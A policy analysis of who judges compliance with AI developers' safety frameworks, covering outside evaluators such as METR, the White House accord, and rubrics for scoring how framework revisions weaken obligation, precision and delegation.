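The developer itself is nearly always the one that judges, before each release, whether its model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, although outsiders saw much more of the evidence in 2026 than before. A court can decide whether a developer kept its safety policy only after somebody sues, and few decisions under these policies are likely to get that far.

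### From the chief executive to the courts

The last column of the table gives a rough match on Abbott and colleagues' delegation scales.

| Who judges | Who appoints them | What they see | Does the finding bind the company? | Does the public see it? | Nearest delegation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The board | Everything | Yes, unless the board overrules it | If the company chooses | None |
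| Internal safety committee | Management | Most internal evidence | Usually not | Rarely | None |
| Board committee | The board | Reports from staff and auditors | Yes | Rarely | None |
| Outside evaluator | The company | Anything from remote tests to employee-like access | No | Often, with redactions | Public monitoring |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | Whatever the two agree | No | The auditor reports to the board | Confidential monitoring |
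| Government testing institute | The government | What the developer agrees to share | No | Sometimes | Confidential or public monitoring |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Documents, and the model if it demands access | Yes, subject to the EU's courts | Partly | Binding rules with central enforcement |
| Court in a California case | The state | Evidence from both sides | Yes | Yes | Court that only the attorney general can use |

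Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The group also has some authority of its own. According to a passage that METR quotes, it "reviews and approves" the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm.

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some models before release, by agreement with the developer. The standard they apply may not be public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the US government and leading developers had agreed on a new voluntary framework in August 2026 without publishing its rules.

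Of the bodies outside the company, the European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can, from August 2026, demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. But the AI Office applies the Act, and a company's framework is only evidence of how the company means to comply, so a developer could keep its framework and still break the law.

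### Why an internal committee is not delegation

An internal committee is part of the company whose promise it applies, so it is not a third party. Management appoints and pays its members and can dissolve the committee. A legal adviser in a foreign ministry is in much the same position. She may tell the minister that a plan would break a treaty, and the minister may listen, but the state has not given an outsider the authority to interpret the treaty.

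The boundary between internal and outside review is less clear when management can't control the reviewers. A country's highest court is part of the state but can rule against the government, partly because ministers can't dismiss the judges. A committee of independent directors might have some similar protection. A scorer should still give such a committee zero for delegation, but record separately whether the managers under review can remove its members.

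### Wording that leaves the judgement to the company

The table places some phrases on the ladder of reviewability, which runs from full review through reasonableness and good faith to no review. The company phrases come from the policy versions that METR collected in December 2025.

| Text | Wording | Review a court could apply, if it had jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No release of a highly capable model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Full |
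| Amazon | The development team will apply "appropriate safeguards" | Full or reasonableness |
| Meta | Development stops if a model "is assessed to have reached" the critical threshold and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Probably reasonableness, since the text names no assessor |
| xAI | Thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" | Nothing to review, because this is only a permission |
| Seoul commitments | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Reasonableness at most |

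None of these phrases expressly reserves the judgement to the company, so a judge could decide whether risks were "sufficiently minimized", as the International Court of Justice decided what was "necessary" in the Nicaragua case. But where no court has jurisdiction, every phrase in the table ranks at the bottom of the ladder, because the company judges its own compliance even without a self-judging clause.

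California requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, so someone outside the company could judge whether they have. This gives developers' lawyers a reason to add words such as "in our judgement". That edit is worth looking for when comparing versions of a framework, because it could weaken a promise without changing its verb or threshold.

Even under full review, the company would still decide how much risk is acceptable. Singhal points out that Meta promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and that Meta judges what is acceptable. The international guide on safety standards instead defines tolerable risk by the current values of society. A court enforcing the framework could check whether Meta had applied its own standard, but could not impose a stricter one. Singhal therefore argues that laws requiring these frameworks reinforce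 the developers' control.

### What outside evaluators could see and say in 2026

All twelve policies in METR's collection mention accountability, though often only as an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has provided for outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. METR's template for developers, which draws mainly on the EU Code, would give outside evaluators a model's reasoning traces and a version of the model with minimal safeguards. But in an earlier draft, METR wrote only that independent assessment "may inform decisions".

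In practice, access varied a lot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The exchange seems to have had some influence, because METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines set out in the updated review.

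A month later, METR had much less evidence. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model remotely on 38 hard software tasks and received a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. The tests alone could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

In October Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stressed that under the terms the company could not veto what the six evaluators published, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that it could require redactions.

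METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers know that they can't check the conclusions against the full evidence.

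One of the verdicts concerned the early warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A third-party interpreter would decide whether they had, yet METR's opinion triggers no safeguard. It resembles one state's protest against another's reading of a treaty, except that nobody owes METR the duty in question.

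The arrangement also falls short of what some evaluators want. In September more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. Redaction rights are hard to reconcile with full editorial control. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, may not meet the condition on other business, since the two companies announced a commercial partnership in December 2025. Anthropic sets a looser test, asking that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

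### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The pledge that six developers signed in September 2026 is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment.
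2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord itself had no dates. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

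On this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor also answers a narrower question than whether the company kept its safety policy, because the controls could work as designed even if the company released a model it had promised to hold back. Because the auditor reports to the board, the company still decides what a bad finding means. Basu (2026) summed up this part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

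Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from accreditation, but the question is good. The United States answered it for public companies' accounts in 2002 by creating a board that inspects audit firms. The accord's four layers include nothing similar.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which several governments and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed in November 2026, promises outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web. That is as loose as the Seoul wording. The accord is firmer on this point because whether a company has an auditor on 31 December is a yes-or-no question.

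### Should the developer keep the last word?

One reason to let developers judge their own compliance is that the people who built a model usually know the most about it. Outside methods are also struggling to keep up because AI systems are evolving faster than the means of evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Secrecy is another reason. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

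Outside review can also be slow. METR published its opinion on the models of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later. A developer that had to wait that long before every release could fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic gave the worry about falling behind such rivals as its reason for dropping its pause commitment.

These arguments justify less than they seem to. Secrecy is a reason to limit what an evaluator publishes, but an evaluator who already sees the secret evidence could decide without publishing it. If speed is the problem, a company could act provisionally and reverse course if the evaluator later disagreed, as long as the release can be undone, which it can't be for a model whose weights anyone can download.

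Expertise matters less when the evidence is ambiguous. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. The decision then depends partly on how much risk to accept, and a company that profits from the release should not decide that alone.

Outsiders can judge badly too. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a poorly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to the effective altruism movement. This criticism supports using several evaluators with different backgrounds, which the AI Evaluator Forum's letter also recommends. It is a weak reason to leave the decision with the developer,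 who has a larger interest in the outcome.

### From adviser to interpreter

A developer could give an evaluator the authority to interpret its safety policy, rather than only advise on it, by adding one sentence: "If the evaluator finds that a model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards for that threshold apply until the evaluator withdraws the finding." The evaluator's role would then be close to binding arbitration. Greater access alone does not give an evaluator this authority, since METR's team could read every file at Anthropic and still have no power to trigger a safeguard.

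The sentence would need safeguards. The evaluator must be able to rule on what the policy's terms mean and whether the controls work, and to open an inquiry uninvited. The company must not be able to dismiss the evaluator during a dispute or escape a finding by changing the threshold. A milder version would let the board overrule the evaluator, but only publicly and with reasons. The company would still make the final decision, but outsiders would know when it had overruled the evaluator.

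Agreement between a company and its evaluator shows little about who decides, because the company may have picked an evaluator that thinks as it does. Suppose both record a verdict on each of twenty models before seeing the other's, and the evaluator is stricter on three. The company's response to those three shows who decides. If it delays or restricts all of them, the evaluator is interpreting the policy in practice, regardless of the contract, but if it releases them on its own terms, the evaluator is an adviser. Publishing both verdicts on each model, with their dates, would reveal very little that a competitor could use.

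METR's November opinion gives an early chance to look for this. If Anthropic's next risk report treats the threshold as crossed, that would be weak evidence on its own, because newer models might have led the company to the same conclusion. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic recorded its disagreement with METR's reading but still delayed a release because of it. Under the White House accord, the sign to watch for is whether the company responds to the first unfavourable audit by changing its controls or by replacing its auditor.

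## What scores of AI safety frameworks measure, with a worked example

Researchers can score a developer's safety framework without seeing the company's internal evidence, because the text is public. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed an early method in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, when only four companies had published frameworks. Graders give a framework seven marks, each from A to F, guided by 21 indicators. Alaga and colleagues illustrated the rubric with hypothetical frameworks and left others to grade real ones.

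Two of the seven criteria resemble dimensions of legalization. Transparency covers precision, since it measures whether two readers could reach different conclusions about what the company promised. External scrutiny covers a weak form of delegation, in which experts review the framework and auditors check how the company applies it.

Obligation has no criterion of its own. The nearest is compliance, which predicts how likely the company is to keep its commitments, given its incentives and internal monitoring. A company could easily comply with a framework in which every sentence used "may". Undemanding promises even score better on feasibility, which measures how difficult the commitments are to meet. A framework that demanded nothing should fail on credibility, which assesses whether it would keep risks acceptable, but readers would notice the problem only if they saw both grades.

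Partly for this reason, Alaga and colleagues advised against a single overall grade. A framework with an F for credibility and for robustness could still get a respectable average if it had an A for everything else. For graders who need one number, they suggested multiplying the rubric's three groups of criteria:

(w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance).

Multiplication penalises a very low grade in any group, but the weights in this formula don't affect the ranking because they multiply every framework's score by the same factor, w₁w₂w₃. To make effectiveness count for more, a scorer would have to use the weights as exponents, as in effectiveness^w₁ × adherence^w₂ × assurance^w₃.

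### Sixty-five criteria and three dimensions

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks with a more detailed scheme. The overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54%. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score means that a framework is far from that standard. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the pause commitment. SaferAI, the scorers' organisation, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

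The table sorts some of the items in both schemes by dimension.

| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and colleagues | No separate item | Clarity, comprehensiveness | Expert review, implementation audits | Credibility, feasibility, staff incentives |
| Stelling and colleagues | Policy on pausing; lower marks for discretionary wording | Numerical thresholds, exactly defined safeguards | Outside review, replication and audit | Risk officer, risk culture, range of risks covered |

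Most frameworks use discretionary language for pausing development, one of the most important decisions they cover. Stelling and colleagues give such wording lower scores, but they accept that flexibility may suit a document that helps a company learn how to manage new risks. Flexibility is a bigger problem if regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to the text.

Because the penalty for discretion is part of every criterion, a reader can't tell whether a score of 25% reflects a hedged promise, a vague one or one with little detail. The penalty also doesn't always separate strong wording from weak. On the pause criterion, OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" at critical thresholds and xAI's statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" both earned 50%. Each criterion has a checklist with several elements, so two texts can reach the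 same score in different ways.

Delegation counts for little in the overall score. Under the published weights, the criteria on outside review, replication and audit make up about 11% of it. Most of these criteria assess whether outsiders examine the company's work, not whether the company must accept their findings. Unusually, a third party's verification that safeguards are sufficient can replace the marks for the company's own description and evidence. This resembles the idea that precision matters less when somebody else applies the rule, but no company scored high enough on verification for the replacement to affect its score.

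### The same promises, different conduct

Wang and colleagues instead scored what sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments had disclosed about their conduct by the end of 2024. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The strength of the text can't explain that gap, because the companies had signed nearly identical commitments.

Vague wording can make a company look more compliant. The commitments included "protecting children" but set no standard for it, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. It might not have got the point if the commitment had been more exact. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many because they made no audio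 or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

Vagueness also made scoring harder. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and settled the rest by discussion. If each gave a point about half the time, they would have agreed on roughly half by chance, so their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. In effect, they are asking for more precision so that others can measure compliance.

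### What developers change when they revise

The rubric of Alaga and colleagues gives credit for revising a framework regularly, which makes sense if revisions improve the framework. To check what revisions do, Zhu collected 43 framework texts from the twelve developers, including files that a developer had replaced without changing the version label. Zhu also collected the changelogs and announcements in which developers explained their revisions. Seven developers had published at least two versions, which gave nineteen pairs of successive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in 710 entries, each of which followed one commitment from the old text to the new or recorded a newly added one.

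A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. For the strength of the obligation, Zhu used a ladder with four rungs:

1. "Must", "will", "commit to" and present-tense statements of practice.
2. "Intend to", "aim to" and "expect to".
3. "May", "could" and "consider".
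4. "Recommend" and "encourage".

Putting the present tense on the top rung is generous, but Zhu's reason is that policy documents normally use it for standing commitments.

The ladder was only one of the six tests, and Zhu rejected a study based on verbs alone. Most of the material changes are changes of scope, actor or consequence, which a coder who looked only at verbs would miss. Microsoft, for example, had written that it "will have an explicit discussion" about improving its framework every six months. The new version keeps those words but changes the interval to twelve months. Meta had written "we will not release" a model that reached the high-risk threshold. Its new framework has "we will not deploy" such a model externally "unless" there is strong evidence that the safeguards work. The verb is as firm as before, but the ban is now conditional.

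Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. This count treats commitments that became stronger in one way and weaker in another as weakened, but leaving them out lowers the share only to 70%. The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Including them lowers the share to just under half of all material changes.

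### Changes that the changelog leaves out

For eight pairs, the developer had published an account of the revision, and Zhu checked how many of the material changes these accounts disclosed. Under the strict standard, an account had to make clear that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction, although it could do so by describing a whole class of commitments. The accounts did not meet this standard for 252 of 392 material changes (64%). Under the lenient standard, an account only had to name the commitment or its class, and the accounts still did not do so for 30% of the changes.

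Google DeepMind's announcement of version 3.0 of its framework shows the difference between the standards. The company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but one level had lost its only number. A reader would know that the levels had changed but would not guess that one had become vaguer. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its commitments in version 3.0 of its policy, but 58 of that revision's 86 material changes still failed the strict test.

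Weakened, removed and relocated commitments failed the strict test more often than strengthened ones (70% compared with 52%). Under the lenient test, the rates were almost the same (33% and 30%). Developers seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but they are less likely to make clear that a commitment got weaker. Zhu does not infer that they intended to hide anything, since the people who write a changelog may be more interested in what they added.

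A redline, which is a copy of the text with every edit marked, reveals more than a changelog and version history. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, while the changelog and version history together identified only three under the strict standard. However, a redline does not separate important edits from trivial ones or show whether a commitment became stronger or weaker.

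### AI models as coders

Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding. A Claude system made the first pass through all 710 entries, and Zhu then judged 244 of them individually. A spot-check of 45 of the remaining entries led to one correction. Claude later coded the whole set three more times. Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any of these runs differed from the existing codes, and new instances of Claude coded those entries without seeing the earlier answers.

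Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Their agreement with Zhu's codes, corrected for chance, was 0.94 and 1.00 (1 is perfect) on whether a change was material. It was only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the 0.667 that researchers commonly require for even tentative conclusions. The totals agreed more closely than the individual codes, with 58% of changes in the sample failing the strict test by Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% by the other two models' codes.

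The lenient figure is less reliable than the strict one. It fell from 53% before the re-examination to 30% at the end, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%.

Models from one family may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not show that they are right. Zhu was the only human who coded the texts, and Zhu also wrote the rules and knew the hypothesis. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote the policies behind 117 of the 306 changes to existing commitments. If the models are biased for or against their own developer, that could affect the result but not overturn it, because the share of weakened, removed or relocated commitments is still 67% without Anthropic. The best remaining check would be for several people to code a sample without seeing Zhu's answers, and Zhu has published the materials they would need.

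### Scoring four edits

Four edits from Zhu's collection show what happens when a scorer turns such changes into points. The first three are from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and the last is from version 2 of OpenAI's. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Edit | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | AI "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | AI "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
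| Safety case | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
| Oversight | Names three Google councils, joined by "and/or" | "appropriate governance function" |
| Outside access | "We will also continue to enable external research and government access" | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion |

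The scoring scale below is invented for this example. It gives each dimension from 0 to 3 points.

| Points | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A duty with no condition | Numbers, dates or names settle every main term | An outsider's finding binds the company |
| 2 | A duty with a condition that outsiders can check | Numbers, dates or names settle some main terms | The company must answer an outsider's finding in public |
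| 1 | A duty only to try, or one that applies when the company decides it does | The text describes what counts but fixes no number, date or name | Outsiders have assured access to test or review |
| 0 | A permission, or no duty | The company supplies the meaning, as with "appropriate" | Outsiders have no assured role |

The four edits then score as follows.

| Edit | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
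|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Unchanged | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Safety case | 3 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Oversight | Unchanged | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Outside access | 3 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |

**Threshold.** The old text gets 2 for precision because it gives a multiple and a dated baseline, although "e.g." makes the multiple only an example and the text does not explain how to measure AI progress. The new text gets 1 because it describes the kind of acceleration that counts but gives no number or date. A definition imposes no duty by itself, so obligation stays the same. Neither version gives an outsider a role.

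**Safety case.** "Will" with no condition scores 3 for obligation, and "may" scores 0. Both versions score 1 for precision. The old text names two methods and the new text names a kind of monitoring, but neither sets a date or a frequency. Delegation scores 0 because the text gives outsiders no part in the update.

For oversight, naming the councils earns 2 for precision, not 3, because "and/or" leaves open which of them will act. The word "appropriate" earns 0 for precision because the company decides what it means. Delegation is 0 throughout because all three councils are internal. The quoted phrases contain no verb, so the scoring is based on the assumption that the duty to involve a governance body is as strong as before.

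**Outside access.** The old promise says "will" and sets no condition, so it scores 3 for obligation. The new clause lets OpenAI decide whether to involve third parties, so it scores 1. Precision is 1 in both versions because the text describes the access but names no testers and doesn't specify how much access they get. Delegation falls from 1 to 0 because outsiders are no longer promised access.

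Different coding methods would catch different edits. A coder who recorded only verbs would notice that "will" became "may" in the safety case but miss the detail lost from the threshold and the oversight clause, where no verb of duty changed. The dictionary measure of vagueness would flag "necessary" and "appropriate" but miss the loss of "2x", because deleting a number does not add a vague word. Under Zhu's rules, dropping an example introduced by "e.g." might not be a material change, but the threshold edit still qualifies because it also removed the dated baseline and the words "can or".

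### Which edit weakened its framework most?

The answer depends on how the scorer combines the points. The table compares an unweighted sum of the points lost, a rule that a clause is strong only if it has at least 1 point on each of the three dimensions, and a weighted sum. The weights follow the order of importance in Abbott and colleagues' list, with 4 for obligation, 3 for delegation and 2 for precision.

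| Edit | Points lost | All-three rule | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | 3 | Not strong before or after | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Outside access | 2 + 1 = 3 | Strong before, not after | 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11 |
| Oversight | 2 | Not strong before or after | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Threshold | 1 | Not strong before or after | 2 × 1 = 2 |

The safety case and outside access edits tie on the simple sum, but the safety case comes first with the weights. Under the all-three rule, only the outside access edit makes any difference.

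Changing the weights can break the tie in either direction. If the weights for obligation and delegation are w_O and w_D, the safety case loses 3w_O and outside access loses 2w_O + w_D. The safety case is therefore the worse edit whenever obligation has more weight than delegation. A scorer who cares most about who interprets a promise would give delegation more weight than obligation and rank outside access as the worse edit. A scorer who cares most about precision might give it 4 points, obligation 2 and delegation 1. The oversight edit would then rank first with a loss of 8, followed by the safety case with 6, outside access with 5 and the threshold with 4.

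The all-three rule is a poor way to track changes in frameworks that give outsiders no assured role. A clause with no delegation already fails, so a developer could change "will" to "may" in every such clause without affecting the result. Even the one difference in the table depends on counting OpenAI's discretion under both obligation and delegation, which is debatable. If it counted only under obligation, delegation would stay at 1, the clause would pass the all-three rule before and after the edit, and the rule would show no change for any of the four edits.

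The threshold edit ranks last under the simple sum and under each set of weights tried here. It would overtake the safety case or outside access only if precision had several times the weight of the other dimensions, and it can never overtake the oversight edit, which lost more precision. Yet the threshold edit may matter most in practice, since a threshold determines when other safeguards apply. The deletion of "can or" is especially important but doesn't change the score. A model that could double the pace of AI research, but that nobody has yet used that way, would have crossed the old threshold, on a natural reading, but not the new one. The new wording might be easier to check, because actual use leaves a record. The edit reduced how much the framework demands, or its depth, which scores for obligation, precision and delegation don't measure.

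### Keeping the scores separate

Reporting the three scores separately avoids most of these problems. Readers can see that the safety case went from 3 to 0 on obligation, while outside access fell on both obligation and delegation, and they can apply their own weights. They couldn't do this if they knew only that each commitment lost 3 points. Separate scores also show how to reverse each change. Restoring "will" would undo most of the weakening of the safety case commitment, but to restore the outside access commitment, OpenAI would have to give outsiders assured access again. If someone disputes the delegation score for outside access, the disagreement affects that entry and not the whole ranking.

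Separate scores would still not reflect the deletion of "can or", so a scorer should print the old and new wording beside the scores, as Zhu does for the main examples.

A complete framework has too many clauses for most readers to compare one by one, so a scorer could summarise a revision by counting how many clauses rose or fell on each dimension. In these four edits, obligation fell twice, precision fell twice, delegation fell once and no score rose. These counts need no weights, and renumbering the steps of each scale in the same order would not change them.
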